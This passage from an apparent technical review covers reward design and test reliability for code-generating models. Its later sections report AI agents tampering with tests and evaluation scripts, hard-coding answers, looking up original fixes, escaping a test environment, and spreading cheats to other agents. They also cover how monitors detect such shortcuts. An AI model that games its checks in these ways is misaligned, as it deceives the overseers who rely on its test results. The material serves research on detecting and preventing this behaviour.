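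Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Only the third exposes the ReLU shortcut, because the first two keep the inputs positive. A kernel that fails any of these tests counts as incorrect, and its speed does not enter the average. Zhang and colleagues kept the input shapes fixed because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it faster.

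They also changed the baseline to use a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which is available on recent NVIDIA chips and which a programmer can turn on in PyTorch with one line of code. KernelBench had left it off, so a kernel could look fast just by using it. The table gives GPT-5.5's average speed-up on the two easier levels.

| | Original evaluation | With hidden tests only | With hidden tests and faster baseline |
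|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Sequences of operations | 1.67 | not given | 0.85 |

For sequences of operations, the faster baseline alone lowered the average to 0.88, so the hidden tests made little further difference. Across all levels, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average. A stricter gate could not have corrected the baseline error, because it also inflated the scores of correct kernels. The speed score also does not account for memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

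### Catching false speed-ups

Testing on more varied inputs doesn't catch programs that produce correct output with a kernel that does no useful work. In the simplest case, described in *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a copy of the PyTorch reference passes every correctness check and runs at about the original speed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six related shortcuts, including code that defines a kernel and never calls it. The gate therefore has to check how the program gets its result as well as whether the result is right.

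*MusaCoder* (2026) adds such a condition. A kernel earns credit for speed only if it compiles, gives correct results and does not fall back on forbidden PyTorch operations. An implausibly large speed-up also counts as a failure.

Hardware specifications can help a designer decide what is implausible. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works through the multiplication of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on an NVIDIA H100 chip. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format used, so the calculation needs at least

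137 billion / 990 trillion per second = 0.138 milliseconds

Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the computation, so the limit stays at 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel records a time below that, something is wrong. Unlike a fixed cap on the speed-up, this limit rules out only impossible results. A false time above the limit can still get through, so the lab recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand.

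*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checked kernels as they ran and also used a language model to review their code. Together, these checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common fault was computing at lower precision than the task required. Others included interfering with the timer and reusing stored results.

Dai and colleagues used file permissions to stop their agent from changing the checking and timing scripts. They also blocked calls to ready-made PyTorch functions, gave the agent no web access, and let each kernel warm up before timing it several times. But they kept KernelBench's five random inputs, so shortcuts like the one for ReLU may still pass their correctness check.

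### How much a faster kernel should earn

The speed score behind the gate can matter as much as the gate itself. Dai and colleagues compared two rewards that both gave −1 to incorrect kernels. One paid correct kernels their speed-up over torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler. The other used fixed steps:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch | 2 |
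| Correct and more than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile | 3 |

The two rewards led to similar shares of correct kernels, 96.8% with the raw speed-up and 98.8% with the steps. But with the steps, the kernel beat torch.compile on 96.8% of tasks, compared with 60.4% with the raw speed-up, and the average speed-up was 2.11 instead of 1.25.

If the reward is the raw speed-up, a 20-fold gain on one easy task counts as much as matching the compiler on 20 tasks, and going from slightly slower than the compiler to slightly faster adds almost nothing. The steps add a full point for that improvement whenever the kernel already beats ordinary PyTorch. They also limit the damage from a faulty measurement. A false 374-fold speed-up earns 3 points, the same as a real improvement of 6% over both baselines. The checks remain necessary because a kernel with a false time still gets the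 highest reward.

Other systems keep a continuous score but compress it. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) gives fully correct programs a reward based on the logarithm of their speed-up and stops increasing it at 16-fold. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct results, and a speed bonus of

min(0.375·(log₂ s)², 1.5)

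where s is the speed-up. A kernel that is twice as fast earns a bonus of 0.375, and one that is four times as fast earns the maximum of 1.5. The bonus needs to be behind the correctness gate, which the paper's description of the reward as hierarchical implies. In a plain sum, a wrong kernel that ran four times as fast would earn 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, more than the 1.4 for a correct kernel with no speed-up.

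### Test suites that catch mistakes

A test suite does its job if it accepts correct programs and rejects faulty ones. *Ockhamareto* measures both by running each generated suite on a correct reference function and on many mutants, copies of the function with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. A suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests detects the change. The basic reward is

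q = 0.2·(share of tests that the reference passes) + 0.8·(share of mutants killed)

and a suite that does not run gets 0. Running is therefore a hard gate, and correctness and mutation score form a weighted sum behind it.

The reward gives no weight to coverage, the share of the function's code that the tests execute, because a generator can easily raise it without checking that the output is correct. For the sorting function, a test that only checks that the function returns something would execute most of the code, but it would accept a list in the wrong order. It would also miss a mutant with a reversed comparison, so it would add little to the mutation score.

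On the main benchmark, training a 4-billion-parameter model with the full method raised the share of mutants killed from 14.5% to 49.9%. Statement coverage rose from 21.6% to 63.1%, although the reward did not include it. With the basic reward alone, the share of mutants killed reached only 18.9%. The rest of the gain came with two additions, a bonus for concise suites and separate credit to each test for the mutants it was the first to kill.

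Mutants are artificial, so a generator could learn to catch them without learning to catch real mistakes. *Ockhamareto* checks for this with a benchmark of incorrect programs that people submitted to programming contests. The trained model's test suites rejected 44.6% of them, compared with 11.6% before training and 32.4% for MIST-RL, an earlier method that writes one test at a time.

The gate on the conciseness bonus is weaker than the paper claims. It is meant to exclude suites that give up quality to become shorter, but a longer suite can never disqualify a shorter one. A suite loses the bonus if another suite in the group is at least as good and at least as short, and is either better or shorter. If one suite has five tests and a quality of 0.7 and another has two tests and a quality of 0.4, both receive the bonus, and an optional part of it favours the shorter one. The quality score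 presumably kept the generator from writing ever shorter suites, and the trained model still averaged 2.6 tests.

Because correctness has a low weight, a suite with wrong tests can also outscore one without any. A suite whose tests all accept the reference and together kill half of the mutants scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60. A suite that kills 70% of the mutants scores 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68, even if two of its five tests reject the reference. In the experiments, the reference passed a smaller share of the tests than with MIST-RL on four of the five benchmarks. The largest gap, 57.6% against 85.0%, was on tests for real open-source projects.

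A developer who has a correct reference can delete the tests that reject it. Without one, those tests stay in the suite and will reject correct programs if the suite is later used as a gate for generated code.

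## How often tests accept wrong artifacts and reject right ones

Under a hard gate, other scores count only if the artifact passes the tests, and the test result can be wrong even when the generator isn't exploiting the tests. A false pass is a wrong artifact that the tests accept, and a false failure is a right artifact that they reject. How much a developer can trust a pass depends on how often the tests make each error and on what share of the candidates were right.

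### What a pass is worth

Let t be the true-pass rate, the share of right artifacts that the tests accept, and f the false-pass rate, the share of wrong artifacts that they accept. If a share π of the candidates is right, then

share of passes that are right = π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose the tests accept 95% of right sorting functions and 5% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are right, 190 right functions and 40 wrong ones pass, so 83% of the functions that pass are right. On a harder task, only 20 of the 1,000 might be right. Then 19 right functions and 49 wrong ones pass, so only 28% of the functions that pass are right, although the tests are just as accurate.

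On the harder task, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4% for 83% of passing functions to be right again. Removing every false failure would barely help, because the 20 right functions would still make up only 29% of the 69 passes. When right artifacts are rare, the false-pass rate largely determines how likely a passing artifact is to be right.

### Small test suites and their replacements

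Researchers working on automatic program repair encountered false passes long before language models wrote much code. Repair systems at the time changed a buggy program until it passed its tests. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the patches reported for three such systems and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong, and that most of the wrong ones deleted functionality. If a program crashes while sorting, a patch that removes the sort will stop the crash, and the program may then pass a weak test suite.

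Benchmarks for language models had a similar weakness. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that this lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. About 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

Larger test suites can also give wrong results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used MBPP, a similar benchmark with about three tests per problem, and EvalPlus's extra tests for it, about 105 per problem. Of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. Zhang later audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests during training but failed the extra ones. About 48% were verifiably wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 60%. The others failed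 for reasons that included extra tests that rejected correct code, inputs that the task did not allow, and time limits.

Having a language model write missing tests can make false failures much more common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software tasks in which 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### What audits of SWE-bench found

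The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the human developer's original change. Before the benchmark's release in 2024, three engineers reviewed each task to exclude unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of its 500 tasks, the ones that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

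In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the task description did not specify. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

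Tests like these can also favour a generator that has memorised the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to complete from the description. In one of them, its reasoning recalled a parameter from the project's later release notes.

METR found far fewer false failures than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, across 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The two results are compatible. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, and OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR also counted only valid patches that the tests had actually rejected, while OpenAI looked for any test that could reject one.

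In METR's study, described earlier, the larger problem was patches that passed the tests but that maintainers would not merge. Adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, the share of patches they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed. The gap was similar when patches they rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable were counted as mergeable, so minor objections do not explain it. However, a working patch rejected for its code quality is not a false pass, because the tests were not meant to catch such faults.

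After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. Low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the pipeline.

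If about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass broken ones that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes are probably wrong solutions to tasks with too few tests. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task description left out.

### Weak tests in training

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) measured false passes in TACO, a training set of programming-contest problems. About 40% of the problems had five tests or fewer. The original tests caught 89.3% of a collection of wrong programs, a false-pass rate of 10.7%. At that rate, if 2% of a generator's programs were right and the tests accepted all of them, 16% of the programs that passed would be right.

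One test-generation system has a language model write two programs for each problem. One generates ordinary, extreme and difficult inputs, and the other checks that each input satisfies the problem's constraints. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. With the best model, the generated tests caught 95.6% of the wrong programs. Those programs were synthetic and came from the same method that the system uses to choose which tests to keep, so the tests may catch fewer of a real generator's mistakes.

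Ye and colleagues also wanted to catch what they call slow positives, programs that are correct but too inefficient. A sorting function that compares every pair of records will pass on a list of ten but may take hours on a list of a million. Their system therefore always keeps the longest inputs. If speed matters, running the program on large inputs with a time limit can test part of it directly, without a proxy.

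They then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weak tests:

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 57.2% |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 16.4% | 56.7% |
| 10,000 after removing easy and barely tested ones | 17.5% | 57.7% |
| 10,000 filtered problems with the new tests | 19.4% | 58.8% |

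With the random problems, the reward quickly approached 1. In nearly every group, all the samples passed, so the advantages were close to zero and the model learned little. If the reward had included a proxy score for samples that passed, that score alone would have determined the updates in those groups. Weak tests can therefore increase a proxy's influence even when a hard gate limits it to passing samples.

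*The Verification Horizon* addresses both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from changes to public repositories and requires the tests to fail before the human fix and pass after it. This guarantees that the tests accept one right solution, but they may reject all the others. So the team added a quality judge, an agent that explores the repository and runs commands to check whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests match them. It found instructions that depended on private chat messages and tests that expected a spelling mistake in the output.

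On tasks that people had labelled, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91 to 95 for clarity but only 75 to 81 for the match between instructions and tests. Tasks that an internal model never solved were much more likely to be flawed than tasks it usually solved, so when every sample in a group fails, the cause may be the task rather than the generator.

Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the Qwen Team reports this only as training curves, without final figures, and two of the three benchmarks have the faulty tests described above.

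### Why more samples do not help

A developer with enough computing power can keep sampling programs until one passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined this method when the tests accept some wrong programs, and found a ceiling on accuracy that more computing cannot raise. This follows from the formula for the value of a pass, which depends on t, f and π but not on the number of samples.

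On the harder sorting task, each draw has a 6.8% chance of passing the tests, and a function that passes is correct only 28% of the time. Drawing more functions raises the developer's chance of getting one that passes, from about half with ten draws to almost certain with 100, but it doesn't make that function more likely to be correct.

When tasks vary in difficulty, allowing more draws per task can lower the share of passing programs that are right. Suppose that 20% of the programs drawn are right on the easier half of the tasks, and 2% on the harder half. With one draw per task, 70% of the programs that pass are right, because most come from the easier tasks. With unlimited draws, every task returns a program, so half the programs come from the harder tasks and only 55% are right overall. A developer who loses more from a wrong program than from no program should stop sampling early on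 the hard tasks.

Later theory considers verifiers that give a score instead of a verdict, so the developer can demand a higher score when there is budget for more samples. Gupta and Joshi summarise a result by Florian Dorner and colleagues that the best achievable accuracy depends on how the verifier behaves at its strictest settings, where it accepts almost no wrong outputs. Developers cannot predict that accuracy from measurements at small budgets. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the verifier's behaviour with the generator's coverage, roughly how well its outputs include the good ones, to calculate exactly how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible.

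A proxy score applied after the gate can raise the share of accepted programs that are right if it adds information about correctness. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by t/f, which is 19 in the example. Suppose a judge model gives full marks to 10% of the right programs that pass and to 1% of the wrong ones. Requiring full marks as well multiplies the odds by another ten and raises the share from 28% to 80%, but it takes about 420 draws to get each accepted program instead of 15. If the judge makes the same errors as the tests, so that it gives full marks to right and wrong passing programs equally often, the share stays at 28% despite the extra draws.

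### Training with a noisy gate

Training can tolerate false passes better than resampling can, at least when they occur at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a pass/fail reward that is wrong at fixed rates. On average, the advantage of a right sample exceeds that of a wrong one by

(t − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If t is greater than f, training makes right samples more common. If the two are equal, it has no direction, and if t is smaller, it makes wrong samples more common. The share of right samples does not affect the sign. On the harder sorting task, 72% of the rewarded functions are wrong, but t − f is 0.90 and training still moves towards the right ones, because any given right function is 19 times as likely to earn the reward as any given wrong one.

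They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| True-pass rate | False-pass rate | t − f | Solved at first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
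| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows with t − f = 0.3 differ only in the type of error, and false passes did more harm. The formula can explain this through σ. When 12.8% of samples are right, as on a hard prompt, σ is 0.19 with only false failures and 0.44 with only false passes, so the gate with false failures pushes more than twice as hard towards right programs. When 90% are right, as on an easy prompt, the values are 0.44 and 0.17, so false failures slow training more than false passes do.

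Rad and colleagues also argue that noise changes how fast the generator improves but not its final accuracy, as long as t exceeds f. Their runs of 1,410 steps were too short to confirm this. With a KL penalty, their own analysis predicts that training settles at a level that depends on t − f, so noise would lower the final accuracy too.

The effect of wrong test results on training also depends on how the errors are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of samples. If a group is reversed with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times its normal value, so it keeps the right sign as long as q is below one half. With 20% of groups reversed, the model came within one point of its score with clean tests, although the interval includes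 a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing results separately for each sample lowered the score more. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed, 0.864 when all of a sample's results were reversed together, and 0.854 when each test was reversed independently, compared with 0.900 for clean tests.

### Errors that repeat

Both experiments redraw the errors at every step, but a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. If the sorting tests never include two customers who share a surname, a function that scrambles the order of such customers earns the same reward as a correct one. In Rad and colleagues' model, the initially most common approach tends to displace the other rewarded approaches. So if 30% of the generator's functions initially scramble shared surnames and 10% are correct, the scrambling version would probably displace the correct one.

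*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted repeatable errors in the checker for simple arithmetic problems and found that the type of error determined whether training slowed, stalled or collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted answers that opened with "Certainly". An error that occurred only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from triggering it.

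Natural false passes did much less harm in Zhang's experiment. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, using either the original MBPP tests or the extra ones, with five random seeds for each. Reward was 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on problems outside the training set, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and the upper bound on the loss from using the original tests was 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were false passes did not grow during training, and the model already made the same mistakes before training.

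The difference may come from how easily one habit can spread across problems. Writing "python" earns a reward on every arithmetic problem, but a program that wrongly passes the tests for one MBPP task does not help with the next. On the task with the most persistent false passes, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were different. The result covers small models and short runs, so it does not rule out growth with larger models or longer training. Training did have the opportunity to reinforce false passes, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass and all the positive advantage went to code that failed the extra tests.

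### What each error costs under each formula

The formula that combines the scores determines how much a test's mistake affects the generator. Suppose the tests judge four programs. They reject a correct program with a proxy score of 0.8 and accept an incorrect one with a proxy score of 0.4. They correctly reject the other two, which are incorrect and also have proxy scores of 0.4. The table gives the GRPO advantages, with the pass-only bonus as the hard gate and α = β = 0.1 in the banded score.

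| Reward | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Banded score | −0.45 | +1.73 | −0.64 |
| Weighted sum, tests 0.6, proxies 0.4 | −0.12 | +1.67 | −0.77 |
| Weighted sum, tests 0.3, proxies 0.7 | +0.93 | +1.07 | −1.00 |

Under the hard gate, the right program gets the same negative advantage as the two failures, and the wrong one gets all the positive advantage. The banded score and the test-heavy sum slightly reduce the effect of the false failure but barely reduce that of the false pass. Only the proxy-heavy sum makes the right program more likely, and only because the proxy happens to be right. A wrong program with a proxy score of 0.8 would get the same +0.93.

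The full gate doesn't protect against unreliable tests when the only artifact that passes in a group is a wrong one, because GRPO then gives that artifact an advantage of +1.73, however small its reward is.

The ranking of the formulas changes when the tests reject every sample, for example because they require a function name that the description never mentions. The generator then learns nothing false from a hard gate, but a banded score or a weighted sum trains it on the proxies alone. The Qwen Team found that flawed tasks are common among those a model never solves. This is a concern for HERO and similar methods, which get much of their benefit from groups in which every sample fails. A good reward model may still rank the right programs first in such a group, but the tests can't confirm that it does.

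Finding the faulty tests before training helps under any of these formulas. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them against both sets of tests. The share of passing programs that failed the extra tests predicted on which tasks training would reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these rewards. An audit like this needs a second, stricter suite and a person to read a sample of the programs on which the two suites disagree, because about half of the programs that Zhang's extra tests rejected were not verifiably wrong.

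## When the generator satisfies the tests without doing the task

Most of the false passes counted so far were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. A generator can also produce a false pass without doing the task. Instead of sorting the customer records, a function might recognise the lists used in the tests and return stored answers. An agent working in a software repository has more options, such as weakening the tests or finding the original developer's fix. Some of Sakana AI's GPU kernels avoided the correctness check. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special kind of false pass, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness rather than passively benefiting from a gap in the tests.

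The tests' error rate can therefore rise during training even if nobody changes the tests. On the harder sorting task, 2% of the candidate functions were right, the tests accepted 5% of the wrong ones, and 28% of those that passed were right. Suppose the generator then learns a shortcut that gets half of its wrong functions past the tests. The pass rate rises from 7% to 51%, but only 4% of the functions that pass are now right. An audit from before training would still show the tests accepting only 5% of wrong functions.

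A hard gate increases the reward that such a shortcut adds. Suppose a function that passes the tests earns 0.3 plus 0.7 times its proxy score, and one that fails earns 0. If a shortcut makes a failing function with a proxy score of 0.8 pass, its reward rises from 0 to 0.86. Under a weighted sum with the same weights, the function already earns 0.56 while failing, so the shortcut adds only 0.3. With a gate, a shortcut may be the only way for the generator to earn any reward on a task that it almost never solves without one. If one sample in a group of eight passes this way and the other seven fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives each of the others −0.38.

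### Shortcuts in repository tasks

The Qwen Team used an automated review to look for shortcuts in its agent's attempts to repair software. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. The agent passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
|---|---|---|
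| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Pass rates were above average only when the agent retrieved the solution or looked up an outside fix, and for outside fixes the difference was 1.7 percentage points. The Qwen Team concludes that closing known leaks had reduced the benefit of the other behaviours. That is plausible, but an agent may also tamper because it is stuck on a hard task, which would lower the pass rate even if tampering sometimes worked. Solutions may also be easiest to find for well-known bugs that the agent could have fixed anyway.

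*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing tasks. Models' pass rates were 28.6 points higher on the 28 tasks that an AI attacker could exploit than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty, but most of this gap reflected how easy the tasks were to pass.

To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen Team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edits. When the record matches a known high-risk pattern, the training update penalises the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list of patterns. The results in the table are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

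| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the total would choose the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks cleanly. Late in that model's training, the pass rate could keep rising while clean solutions fell sharply.

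The same monitor supplied the penalty and determined which solutions counted as clean, so a shortcut it missed would count as a success. The generator might have learned partly to avoid detection. But the total pass rate fell by 7.7 points, which suggests that the generator also gave up some shortcuts. If it had only replaced visible shortcuts with hidden ones that worked equally well, the rate should have stayed about the same.

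### Passing one test and failing the rest

Hidden tests give a measure that doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. The prompt showed one test for each problem, and the reward depended on passing that test, with a small deduction for long code. They ran the experiment ten times with different random seeds, then ten more times with a penalty for suspected cheating. To compute the penalty, they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and ran a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

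| Result after 120 steps | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of problems on which the visible test passed | 68% | 50% |
| Average share on which every test passed | 1% | 29% |
| Runs with a gap above 30 points | 7 | 2 |
| Runs that passed almost nothing | 2 | 1 |

In the seven unpenalised runs with a large gap, the model passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of the problems but passed every test on only one problem in 60. Another unpenalised run counts as "alive and honest" under the paper's criteria because its gap was small, but it fully solved no problems. With the penalty, seven runs kept the gap below 30 points and fully solved 23% to 45% of the problems. Of the other two penalised runs, one narrowly crossed the 30-point threshold, and the other passed the visible test on 92% of the problems but every test on only 7%. A single run could easily have made the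 penalty look useless or far more effective than it was.

### How often current models try

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models on 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects. The models could read the code but not change it, they had no network access, and no later versions of the code were available. Gui recorded attempts to recover the original fix, from looking for later changes in the project's history to searching the rest of the computer. Nearly every model made such attempts, mostly on the hardest tasks. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made them on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six.

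Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria on only one of the 20 tasks, and Gui judged that inspecting the installed packages was ordinary work in that case. The criteria are broad enough to catch other innocent searches, so the counts may be too high for some models. The study did not include GPT or Qwen models. Because there was no solution to find, it measures how often models try a shortcut, not how often one succeeds. Gui attributes the behaviour to earlier training in environments that leaked the answers. The traces are consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require the models' training records.

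Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent told to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The table also includes four results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

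| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates describe finished models on a particular set of tasks, so they do not show how often the same models would cheat during further training or on harder tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on security tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

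### When cheating spreads beyond the task

A generator that learns to cheat on tests may also behave worse elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments they knew to be exploitable. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other settings, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those environments greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, though it kept cheating.

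According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that learned cheating led to more serious misbehaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides narrower evidence that cheating transfers between coding tasks. After three models underwent reinforcement learning in its test environment, 10% to 14% of their LeetCode solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

The main limitation of Anthropic's 2025 study is that the researchers told the model about the cheats. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, without a prompt to look for exploits. The Anthropic result is therefore better evidence about what can happen after a model learns to cheat than about how likely a model is to learn to cheat.

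Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Labelling a cheat as rejected did little to stop other agents from cheating, so a gate that rejects a shortcut but leaves it in a shared record can still help it spread.

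### Hidden tests and isolated environments

A generator cannot hard-code answers to tests that it cannot see. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and doesn't tell the agent that they exist. Comparing results on the visible and hidden tests exposes hard-coded answers, but not a copied fix, because that passes the hidden tests too. As with any tests, wrong programs can also pass the hidden tests and correct ones can fail them.

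Restricting what the generator can access addresses copying more directly, and it can also stop tampering. Jiang and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and collected its programs. When the model could not edit the tests, the prompt also described hard-coding as acceptable. Removing this permission cut the share of attempts with shortcuts from 22% to 0.9%. When the model could edit the tests, removing the quoted phrase did not help, as the share was 19.5% without it and 16.3% with it. The two settings used different sets of problems, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that access to the tests mattered more than the phrase.

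Isolation can also change benchmark scores considerably. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reran SWE-Bench Pro in a stricter environment that blocked several sources of leaked answers. The score fell by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max and 20.7 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. Some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate lookups, but the result for Opus 4.8 Max weakens Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models have overcome the problem, since a model may behave differently when it can access the answers.

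Gui's traces show that isolation does not remove the tendency to look for answers, so safety depends on the isolation being secure. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a security evaluation.

### Penalties from a monitor

A behaviour monitor can penalise shortcuts that isolation fails to prevent. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the reward

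R = T − λψ

where T is 1 if the program passes the visible tests, ψ is the monitor's suspicion from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty weight. Their own monitor, HackTrace, reads the activations that the model computes while writing code. They compared it with a self-report monitor like the one in the earlier experiment. In the runs below, some problems had a deliberately wrong expected answer, so no honest solution could pass their visible tests.

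| λ | HackTrace: shortcuts among passes | HackTrace: honest passes per attempt | Self-report: shortcuts among passes | Self-report: honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

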